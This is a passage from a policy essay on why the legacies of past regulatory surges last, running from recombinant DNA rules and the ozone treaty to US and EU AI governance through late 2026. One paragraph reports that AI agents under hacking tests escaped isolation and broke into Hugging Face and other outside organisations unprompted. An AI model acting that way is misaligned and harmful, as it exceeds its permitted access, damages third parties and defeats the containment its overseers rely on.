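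| Credits for wind and solar farms | Only for projects that started construction by 4 July 2026 or will operate by the end of 2027 |
| Credits for new nuclear, geothermal and battery projects | Available in full for construction starts until the end of 2033, with restrictions on Chinese involvement |
| Credit for carbon capture | Kept, and raised for companies that use the carbon dioxide to extract oil |
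| Charge on methane from oil and gas operations | Postponed to 2034 |

The methane charge was the only real price on greenhouse gases in the 2022 law. By October 2026 the deadline to start building wind and solar projects had passed, so a new project could qualify for the law's tax credits only if its owner finished it within about 15 months.

Supporters of the 2022 law had expected its investments to protect it, since most of the new factories were going to Republican districts. The investments protected it only partly. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter supporting keeping energy tax credits, but only two House Republicans voted against the final bill in July. Credits for technologies that Republicans already liked survived best.

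### Twelve years between two bills

In October 2010 Joe Manchin, the Democratic governor of coal-producing West Virginia, fired a rifle at a copy of the cap-and-trade bill in a television advertisement for his Senate campaign. Twelve years later he negotiated the Inflation Reduction Act in private with Chuck Schumer, and it could not have passed without his vote.

Manchin's state still depended on coal and gas, but he was bargaining over a different kind of policy from cap-and-trade. In 2021 he blocked a plan that would have fined electricity companies for adding clean power too slowly. Democrats removed the fines but kept the subsidies. The 2022 law included credits for carbon capture, hydrogen and nuclear power, and extra money for projects in areas that had lost coal jobs.

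Clean technology had also become much cheaper. Between 2009 and 2021, the cost of electricity from new large solar farms fell by about 90%, and from wind farms by about 70%. Battery prices fell by nearly 90% over roughly the same period. Chinese manufacturing and European subsidies probably did more to lower these costs than the 2009 stimulus did. Coal's share of American electricity fell from 45% in 2010 to about 20% in 2022, so fewer companies had a reason to oppose the credits. Many more were making money from wind, solar and batteries, and they lobbied for the credits.

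The coalition behind the law included unions, environmental justice groups and the new clean-energy industry, which made it broader than USCAP, but it was also narrower because it did not need any Republican votes. Skocpol had been right that climate campaigners needed more allies outside Washington, and the movement helped make climate spending a priority for Democrats when they had only one large bill to pass. She had also expected a future law to combine a carbon price with payments to every citizen, but this law had neither, and its final negotiation was about as private as any that USCAP had arranged.

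Senate rules made more difference to the outcome than the number of Democratic senators. Democrats and their allies held 59 seats in July 2010, when cap-and-trade failed, and 50 in August 2022, when the Senate passed the Inflation Reduction Act by 51 votes to 50, with the vice-president breaking the tie. Tax credits belong in a budget bill, so Democrats could use reconciliation and avoid the filibuster. In July 2025 Republicans used the same procedure to cut the act and won by the same margin.

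## Which kinds of legacy last, and why

The state carbon markets have outlasted most of the federal limits on greenhouse gases, and the legacies of the recombinant DNA and nanotechnology debates have survived just as unevenly. The table compares eleven legacies from the three episodes, including some that have ended, so that readers can see how those that survived differ from the rest.

| Legacy | Kind | Legal basis | Host | Who benefits from keeping it | Who pays | Status in October 2026 |
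|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines | Soft rules | Condition of NIH grants | NIH | Universities that want one national standard | Research institutions | In force; replacement in draft |
| Institutional biosafety committees | Local review bodies | NIH guidelines | Universities, hospitals, companies | Biosafety staff; institutions that fear accidents | The institution | Active; the draft widens their work |
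| RAC, renamed NExTRAC | Advisory committee | Two-year charter | NIH | People who want public debate | NIH, about $420,000 a year | Unclear |
| Cambridge's DNA ordinance | City law | City powers | City health department | Residents; companies that want settled rules | Permit holders | In force |
| Nanotechnology social-science centres | Research programme | Federal grants | Two universities | Researchers and students | National Science Foundation | Dedicated funding ended around 2016 |
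| EPA's voluntary nanomaterials programme | Voluntary reporting | None | EPA | Almost nobody | EPA and the companies that took part | Ended in 2009 |
| Nanomaterial test methods | Technical standards | OECD members accept each other's test data | OECD and ISO | Regulators, laboratories, exporters | Governments and companies | In use and growing |
| EU rules on nanoscale forms | Regulation | REACH | European Commission and chemicals agency | Workers, consumers | Manufacturers and importers | In force |
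| Federal greenhouse-gas rules | Regulation | Clean Air Act | EPA | The public; clean-energy companies | Car makers, power companies, customers | Mostly repealed; in court |
| State carbon markets | Regulation | State law | State agencies | State budgets; households that get credits | Power and fuel companies, customers | In force; caps tightening |
| Republican opposition to carbon caps | Political alignment | None | Party and campaign groups | Fossil-fuel producers | Donors | Active |

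The federal greenhouse-gas rules and the state carbon markets, which the cap-and-trade campaign did not create, are in the table for comparison.

It is unclear whether the advisory committee still exists. According to a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, the members presented a plan at a meeting with NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya. He praised it, although he had emailed them in May, apparently of 2025, that the committee was closing. NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* still lists 14 members and a charter filed on 24 September 2025. NIH may have renewed the charter as a formality, or it may have decided to keep the committee.

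### Evidence from close referendums

Downs had no data behind his claim that the institutions a surge leaves behind "almost always persist". The economist Zach Freitas-Groff has since collected data on how long laws last, a related question. His paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), describes a history of more than 800 state policies that Americans voted on in close referendums after 1900.

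Freitas-Groff used only referendums that fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Comparing all the policies that passed with all those that failed would be misleading, because a popular policy is more likely both to pass and to last. A measure with 50.5% of the vote probably has about as much support as one with 49.5%, and chance events such as the weather on polling day can decide which becomes law. If the narrow winners and narrow losers differ decades later, the likely cause is the result of the vote. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

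A hundred years after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force. Just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed were also in force, usually because their supporters had won a later attempt in the first few decades. Of every 100 policies that narrowly passed, then, about 20 were no longer in force after a century, about 40 would have been in force anyway, and about 40 were in force because of that vote. Only referendums from before the mid-1920s are old enough for this comparison, but the gap was also over 40 percentage points after 20 and 40 years.

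Freitas-Groff attributes this persistence to a drop in salience after the vote, when campaigners move on and few people care enough to reopen the question. He found no sign that voters changed their minds about a policy or that policies built up support over time. Policies that affected more people, or that got more news coverage before the campaign, were somewhat less persistent, presumably because someone was more likely to revisit them.

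This is encouraging for anyone who wins a law during a short surge, but most of the legacies in the table are not laws that voters approved. Freitas-Groff found similar patterns in smaller samples of state legislation, acts of Congress and foreign referendums. But in Congress, proposals that failed often passed later in a weaker form, so the first vote mattered less. He also counted only later versions of the same policy. If legislators reject a carbon cap and then pass subsidies for solar farms, he counts the cap as absent.

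### Why some laws gain defenders

A policy needs defenders if opponents keep attacking it, though one that everyone has forgotten can survive without them. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, a 2013 article about American reforms, Patashnik and Zelizer ask when a law creates its own defenders, which political scientists call "policy feedback". The usual example is Social Security, the federal pension system, which gave older people an income to protect and a reason to vote.

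Feedback is far from automatic. Even Social Security began badly, because workers started paying the tax in 1937 but would not have received pensions until 1942. Congress moved the first payments forward to 1940 and later made them more generous. Other programmes spread their benefits too thinly. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was meant to help about a dozen distressed cities, but to win votes Congress made 227 congressional districts eligible without adding money. No city got enough money to make the programme worth defending, and it lasted only a few years.

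A law is also more secure if it removes its opponents' source of power. When Congress deregulated air travel in 1978, it also provided for abolishing the board that had protected airlines from competition. Airlines then reorganised or failed, so soon hardly anyone could go back to the old system. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes but did not change the procedure for writing tax bills, which lobbyists then used to get new loopholes.

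Even people who benefit from a law may turn against it if they misunderstand the cost. In 1988 Congress added prescription drug coverage to Medicare, the health programme for older people, and charged the richest beneficiaries up to $800 extra. Opponents claimed that everyone would pay the maximum. Support collapsed, including among poorer people who stood to gain the most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later. The claim that cap-and-trade would cost every family $3,100 worked in much the same way, but it came before the bill could pass.

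Patashnik and Zelizer also think a law starts badly when it passes on a narrow, one-party vote, because the losing party has a reason to keep fighting it. They cite research showing that the more legislators vote against a bill, the more likely a later Congress is to amend it. The Inflation Reduction Act, for example, passed without any Republican votes, and Republicans cut it back three years later.

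Their article summarises other people's research and uses its cases as illustrations, so it does not really test the theory. One figure they quote gives a sense of how common the failures are. A federal spending programme has about a 1% chance of ending in each of its first ten years. At that rate roughly 90% of programmes last ten years, although the risk is higher when the political make-up of Congress has changed since it created the programme.

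Feedback and inertia may protect different kinds of policy. This would explain why the policies Freitas-Groff studied lasted without gaining support, a result that seems to contradict the idea of feedback. Hardly any politician has an opinion on biosafety committees, so inertia is probably enough to protect them. California's carbon market costs companies money and has had powerful opponents since before it opened. Its supporters had to win a referendum in 2010, and they now have state spending and household credits to defend.

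### Four explanations and the cases against them

Attaching a legacy to an existing agency or budget helps it survive neglect, as one would expect from Peters and Hogwood's work on government reorganisation, but doesn't protect it from the agency's own leaders. The NIH guidelines needed no new regulator, because NIH was already giving out the grants. But the EPA had staff, a budget and decades of experience when it repealed its own greenhouse-gas rules. According to Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, the US health department ended 75 of its 273 advisory committees in 2025, including 49 at NIH. Public Citizen campaigns against these cuts, but a committee that depends on one official's signature is clearly easy to close. A legacy can also last without an agency, as Republican opposition to carbon caps has.

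A rule can also last because a profession's work depends on it. Biosafety officers train researchers, inspect laboratories and prepare committee meetings, and their association helped shape the next set of rules. They have had little competition for NIH's attention. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* mentions just over two hundred comments during the drafting of the 2026 policy, hardly more than the 170 letters that NIH received about its revised guidelines in 1978. With so few people commenting, specialists have a lot of influence over details. Their jobs look fairly safe, since NIH officials planning the change promised to build on the "existing strong foundation".

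The social scientists who studied nanotechnology are the clearest counterexample. They were a professional group whose work depended directly on the federal programme, yet their dedicated funding ended. They could offer advice, but no company or university needed their approval. Biosafety officers are in a stronger position because an institution that ignores them can lose its grants.

Low cost to industry helps to explain why companies accepted the DNA rules. Bob Neer, who helped write Cambridge's rules for private companies, told Cambridge Day (2026) that they "turned out to be pretty easy to follow". But the EPA's voluntary nanomaterials programme also cost companies almost nothing, and they mostly ignored it and it did not last. The EPA also wants to repeal the last federal carbon standards for power plants, although they cost the industry very little. State carbon markets and the European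 rules on nanoscale chemicals impose real costs, yet they have survived.

A rule can also become cheaper to follow because it has lasted. Once a company has trained its staff and filled in the forms, it spends little to keep complying, and abolishing the rule would help competitors that have not yet paid to comply. A company that sells chemicals in many countries may even save money by using an accepted OECD test method, because regulators in other member countries will accept the results.

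When states and cities adopt federal rules, those rules can survive locally even if the federal government drops them. The City of Cambridge's ordinance, *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), keeps the last version of the NIH guidelines in force in the city if NIH ever abolishes them. If NIH replaces them, the city's health commissioner can approve the new version, which is approved automatically if the commissioner does nothing for sixty days. Permit holders pay for the staff of the city's biosafety committee, so closing the committee would save taxpayers little. About 130 companies now hold permits.

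Some places copied the idea long after the controversy. Itemlive's *Lynn City Council approves rDNA policy* (2022) describes how Lynn, another Massachusetts city, adopted the NIH guidelines and set up its own committee while trying to attract biotechnology companies. Sam Lipson, who chairs the Cambridge committee, believes Cambridge's rules helped attract the biotechnology company Biogen in the early 1980s. He is not a neutral source, and having Harvard and MIT nearby must have mattered more.

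Local adoption fails when local politics change. Virginia left the north-eastern carbon market after less than three years, and six states abandoned California's plan for a western one. Berkeley's nanoparticle rule attracted few if any imitators. Local adoption is not necessary either, since the test methods spread through international committees, and the biosafety committees spread through a federal grant condition.

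Whether a legacy continues by default may explain more of the table than any of these. An ordinance, an EU regulation or a state carbon market normally continues until somebody changes it. A research grant ends unless somebody renews it, and the EPA planned its voluntary programme for only two years. Once attention has faded, people will most likely do nothing, so legacies that need no renewal have an advantage. The federal greenhouse-gas rules also had no expiry date, but their opponents controlled the agency and still cared about the subject. This explanation comes from looking at eleven cases after the fact, so it needs testing on others.

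### Survival without much effect

A legacy can last for decades and constrain hardly anyone. In 2016, NIH limited the DNA advisory committee, which had once overseen gene-therapy trials more broadly, to exceptional cases. The committee still had members, meetings and a budget, but NIH considered 275 trial plans over roughly the next two years and decided that only three, about 1%, needed the committee's review.

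A programme can survive without having much detectable effect. The north-eastern carbon market was still running in 2012, which made it a success by that measure, but the effect of its loose first cap on emissions was hard to detect. A programme can also be useful without lasting. The 2009 cash grants for wind and solar projects helped the industry through the recession and then ended.

Measuring a rule's effect means estimating what people would have done without it, which is difficult for recombinant DNA. Nobody has linked a public health crisis to this research, which could mean that the precautions worked or that the danger was always small. Most experiments also caused no known harm after the rules for them were relaxed, so the second explanation is probably more important for ordinary laboratory work. This evidence applies less to the deadliest viruses, which laboratories still handle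 under strict containment.

Weak institutions can be useful later, because strengthening an existing one is usually easier than creating one. The north-eastern states already had a working system for issuing and trading permits when they decided to tighten their cap. NIH's draft policy gives existing biosafety committees a wider range of hazards to review. Cambridge has already widened its own committee's role to include issuing permits for conventional research on the more dangerous pathogens, according to the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Laboratory Biosafety*. The city can fine violators of the ordinance only $300 a day, but it can revoke a permit or close a laboratory immediately if there is a severe threat.

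One danger is that a committee can reassure politicians that somebody is dealing with a problem even if the committee has no power over it. Well-known biotechnology firms, for example, have complied voluntarily, which has made it easier to leave companies that are outside the NIH system without binding federal rules.

### The selection problem

This comparison includes recombinant DNA, nanotechnology and cap-and-trade because attention to them faded, so it cannot show how often attention fades. Suppose there had been 20 surges of elite concern since 1970. Whether 6 or 18 of them had faded, choosing three that did would produce the same result.

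Estimating the rate would require a list drawn up without knowing the outcomes. For example, a researcher might list every technology that a national academy of sciences warned about between 1970 and 2000, then follow each one for 25 years. Even that list would leave out warnings that never reached an academy. Freitas-Groff's study is more reliable on this point because he chose policies that had come close to winning, regardless of what happened to them afterwards.

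The choice of episodes also limits what we can conclude about legacies. Public attention faded in all three, so they offer few chances to see whether continuing attention strengthens a rule or attracts opponents who destroy it. Comparing them with an episode in which attention did not fade helps.

### The ozone treaty as a check

In June 1974, a month before Berg's panel published its call for a pause, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and plastic foam because they were cheap, non-toxic and very stable. Molina and Rowland calculated that the gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine.

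A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone, leaving ordinary oxygen. The chlorine then passes that atom to a free oxygen atom and can react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Since ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, losing it would cause more skin cancer.

The early history of concern about ozone resembles the other episodes. Consumers bought fewer spray cans, Oregon banned CFC spray cans in 1975, and federal agencies banned most of them in 1978. Attention then fell. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but its 1984 estimate was only 2–4%. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, cut back its search for substitutes. In 1984, ozone could reasonably have been classed with recombinant DNA, as a surge of concern that ended because the estimated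 risk fell.

In March 1985, governments signed a convention in Vienna that required cooperation on research but no cuts in CFCs. Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third, which none of the models had predicted. In September 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to halve the main CFCs within about a dozen years, and the US Senate approved the treaty in March 1988 by 83 votes to 0.

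The ozone hole must have made it harder for politicians to refuse a treaty, but nobody had yet proved what caused it, and the negotiators tried to base the treaty on older evidence about the global ozone layer. In the same month that countries signed, research flights over Antarctica produced strong evidence that chlorine was responsible. The hole was a real event of a kind that the nanotechnology debate never had.

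Industry also had unusual reasons to cooperate. A fairly small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the large ones could expect to sell the substitutes. An environmental group had sued to make the EPA regulate CFCs further, so American producers risked facing strict rules that their foreign competitors did not. Like Harvard in its fight with Cambridge, the producers preferred one rule for everyone, and in 1986 their trade association endorsed international limits.

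Two of the four explanations for persistence fit the treaty reasonably well: moderate cost to the main companies and early adoption by a state. Atmospheric scientists also had a lasting role, because the treaty requires regular scientific assessments. The treaty began without an established agency of its own. Governments created its secretariat and, in 1990, a fund to help poorer countries comply.

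The treaty also had features that the other episodes' legacies mostly lacked. Members restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with nonmembers. They can also vote to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the result binds all of them without each country having to ratify a new treaty. They used these powers and further amendments to replace the original 50% cut with a complete phase-out, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

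Countries have eliminated nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls. According to a United Nations assessment published in 2023, the ozone layer should recover over most of the world by around 2040 and over Antarctica by around 2066. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government said it would crack down on illegal production, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

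## What became of the 2023 AI initiatives

Concern about ozone had seemed to be fading for several years before the ozone hole revived it, but attention to AI came back sooner. The first wave of concern about AI had largely ended by early 2025, yet in November 2026 voters in Texas and Georgia elected governors who had campaigned partly on halting the construction of data centres, which house the computers AI runs on. In between, governments cancelled or renamed much of what they had set up in 2023, though more of it survived than politicians' speeches in early 2025 suggested.

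### The main products of 2023

Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under it. The reporting rule for the largest models had barely taken effect, because the Commerce Department had proposed detailed quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalized the regulation. More of the provisions on the government's own use of AI survived. In April 2025 the White House replaced Biden's instructions to agencies, but it kept the chief AI officers he had required and still required extra checks on uses that could seriously affect people's rights or safety.

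The US AI Safety Institute survived under another name. The Commerce Department announced it during the Bletchley summit and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let it test their models before release. Leicht thought it more exposed than other countries' institutes because the government had founded it alongside a contentious policy. In July 2024, a Senate committee approved a bill to establish the institute in law (Axios, 2024). It was one of ten AI bills the committee advanced that day, and Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) correctly warned that an election year left too little time to pass them. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it continued to test models. In 2026, National Law Review's *How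 AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* described new voluntary agreements between CAISI and developers to check models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Britain also renamed its institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on crime and national security, and not on bias or free speech. It kept its staff and most of its research on dangerous capabilities. The Labour Party had promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the developers of the most powerful models, but in government it repeatedly postponed the bill. The institute therefore still needed companies' consent to test their models.

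The summits continued but focused less and less on safety. South Korea and Britain held the second one in Seoul in May 2024. France called its meeting in February 2025 the "AI Action Summit" and used it to announce investments. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement. India hosted an "AI Impact Summit" in February 2026. The scientific report that Bengio leads may be the most useful result of Bletchley. It has appeared in two full editions and does not depend on agreement at a summit.

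In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, also made voluntary commitments to the White House to test models for security risks before release and protect them from theft. At Seoul, 16 companies went further and promised to publish safety frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do as a model approached them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Most of the large American developers published frameworks. But each company chose its own limits and could rewrite them, and no outside body could penalise a company for breaking its promise.

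The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models are the only major product of 2023 that became binding law more or less as planned. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no such rules. Legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared, and France, Germany and Italy tried late in the negotiations to replace them with codes of conduct but failed. Negotiators agreed on the text in December 2023. Since August 2025, developers have had to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also evaluate it, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, while Meta refused.

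Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the first real test of these powers may not come for some time.

### How the first wave ended

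California's SB 1047 was the most ambitious American attempt to turn the concerns of 2023 into law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced it in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

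OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress opposed the bill. Wiener weakened it in August, dropping a proposed new regulator and limiting the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but most of the other opponents did not change their position. The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a rule based on a model's size and cost would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

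Five weeks later Trump won the presidency on a platform that promised to repeal Biden's order. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost, which made it harder to argue that the United States could slow down without falling behind. European leaders were having a similar debate. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had blamed heavy regulation for part of Europe's weak growth in a 2024 report. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI.

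The opponents of SB 1047 stayed organised, as Leicht had expected. The technology industry had tried for years, without success, to get a national privacy law that would override state laws. MultiState's *Congress' Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* describes how the industry found another way to try to override state laws in May 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a new political fund with more than $100 million to spend on elections.

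When large developers supported mandatory testing, some opponents of the safety advocates called it regulatory capture, meaning that the companies wanted rules smaller rivals could not afford. Leicht notes that this turned some civil society groups against the advocates as well.

Of the three ways attention can end, defeat by opponents fits best. Most of the people who raised the alarm in 2023 still wanted the rules. Bengio and Hinton had not lowered their estimates of the danger, despite the reassuring studies on pathogens that Leicht mentions. The second ending also partly applies, because the systems that advocates feared did not exist yet, which made it much easier for Newsom to say no.

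The parallel with earlier surges is far from exact. Cap-and-trade failed because it lacked the votes in the Senate, whereas California's legislature passed SB 1047 and the governor vetoed it. Trump did not win the election because of AI, and he cancelled dozens of Biden's other orders on the same day as the AI order. Attention faded mostly in national capitals and at summits. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a trade association's count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

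### State laws and the attempt to override them

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to recommend a better approach, and Wiener used their report to write a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the shutdown requirement, the audits and the liability for catastrophes. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state (usually within 15 days), and protect employees who raise concerns. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. In effect, California made the Seoul promise to publish a framework compulsory but let companies choose what goes into it.

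New York's legislature had passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also had a frontier safety law by September 2026, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In 2026, the Utah Republican legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill with comparable duties, but he plans to reintroduce it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

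These laws could have been short-lived. The House passed the ten-year ban on state AI laws, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill. Trump then sought much the same result through an executive order, which told federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding money from states that had them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The White House justified the order by citing competition with China. Democrats objected, as did Republicans such as Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, who said that an executive order could not block states.

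A year later the order had produced more threats than results. The Justice Department set up a task force to sue states. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as partly preempted. Colorado had rewritten that act in May, before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version had lost important testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). But Colorado's act was mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring, not frontier models. Also in May, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that the industry had asked him to veto.

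### Incidents and warnings in 2026

The administration's position began to shift in the spring, when Anthropic showed outsiders a model called Mythos that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The White House considered requiring government clearance before companies could release certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the FDA's review of drugs. The requirement would have been much stricter than the reporting rule Trump had cancelled sixteen months earlier.

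In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, which are AI systems that take actions on a computer by themselves. The test was supposed to be isolated, but the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. Anthropic also disclosed that its own models had breached outside organisations during tests. These were modest focusing events, since nobody died and most people noticed no effect on their own lives, but they were real examples of something that critics had called science fiction in 2023.

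Legislators responded to the Hugging Face incident within weeks. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment rules to a pending safety bill. House Democrats later asked five frontier developers to report any safety incident to Congress within 48 hours of detecting it.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace and coordination across the industry in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed. Trump called the warnings a "hoax". Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said companies could slow down if they wanted to, without the government telling them to. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no bill with enough support to pass. Several senators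 said Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch, three days after Amodei's essay appeared.

Until then, the revival looked a lot like 2023, with scientists and executives giving warnings and politicians deciding whether to listen. Voters made it different, though their anger was mainly about issues other than those warnings.

### The midterm elections

In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November, and only 6% included AI and data centres.

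Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters said the issue was "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% said it was a "major" factor.

Accounts of the poll differ on what "the issue" was. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, say it was data centres. Lau and colleagues say it was AI and data centres, as does the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The wording matters because a voter who feared uncontrolled AI but had no objection to data centres could answer "crucial" only if the question mentioned AI, while a voter who was furious about a noisy data centre nearby could give that answer to either version.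 Neither version mentions the safety of frontier models.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters. This may not be independent confirmation, because one firm, SSRS, polled tens of thousands of voters for several news organisations (NPR, *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms*, 2026).

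The 56% figure is also less impressive than it sounds because, as in the 2023 poll on priorities, people could choose several issues. Roughly nine in ten called government corruption and the cost of living major factors. When pollsters asked voters to pick the single most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second, according to CBS News (2026). About six in ten said Trump, whose approval stood at 38%, was a factor in their House vote. Democrats would probably have done well even if data centres had not been an issue. Still, AI mattered far more to voters than it had in 2023.

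Votes on ballot measures are better evidence than polls. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a tally of 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. Voters sided with the industry on only one, in the small city of Harwood, North Dakota. Other trackers count differently, and places that put such a measure on the ballot were presumably more hostile to data centres than most, but these caveats are unlikely to fully explain a 40-to-1 result.

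### Data centres and frontier safety are different concerns

People oppose data centres mainly for local reasons. In August 2026 a group of academics asked 1,000 American adults about having one built in their community, and 65% were against it, including 52% of Republicans. They asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, and an article in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* gives the results:

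| Reason given for opposing data centres | Share |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment, such as water use | 28% |
| Effects on quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| General distrust of AI and the industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Only the third of these has much to do with the concerns of 2023, and it would include people worried about many things besides catastrophe. Opposition also grew quickly as more people heard about specific projects. PBS reported that it rose from 49% in a poll early in the year to 61% in the summer.

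The local campaigns also predate the Hugging Face break-in. In November 2025, eight months before it, Goldman (2025), in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*, credited data centres with helping Democrats in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia. Rogue agents therefore cannot have prompted the campaigns, which would very likely have reached the ballot in 2026 anyway.

The two concerns partly overlap, though. CBS News found that most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and that those voters also tended to oppose data centres. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stand for both rising energy prices and the fear of losing one's job to AI. That is plausible, because there are few other places where people can protest against AI in person. But his organisation campaigns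 on AI safety and would like anger about data centres to count as support for its cause.

Fear for jobs is a third concern, and policies that address one concern may do nothing for another. A law that makes a data centre pay for its own power lines would lower its neighbours' bills without making any model safer, and independent audits of frontier models would not save jobs in call centres. The election gave legislators a strong reason to act on AI, but they could satisfy many of these voters without addressing frontier safety. In an October survey, 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI, and pollsters had already found similar agreement in 2023.

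### What Congress has enacted

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on the safety of frontier AI, but it had passed some narrower measures. The defence act for 2026 includes rules on how the armed forces and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires websites to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. State legislatures were working on the same subject, and PYMNTS reported that many of their bills contained similar provisions.

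The most advanced general proposal began as a 269-page draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, described it in June as an attempt to write existing federal programmes into law as well as to preempt the states. As one bill it might have had to go through eight committees, so its sponsors split it up. Saxena reports that eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July and that none had reached the floor by mid-September. The safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. These were the main measures before Congress that autumn:

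| Measure | What it would do | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Require safety frameworks, incident reports and audits; let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced on 23 July; Trahan rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require developers to be able to shut models down; let the government order a shutdown | No floor vote |
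| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Set up a federal programme to test advanced AI | No floor vote |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause advanced development until a new agency exists | Introduced in September |
| Electricity and permitting bill | Protect electricity customers from data-centre costs; change federal permitting | Senate voted 73–25 on 9 November to advance it |
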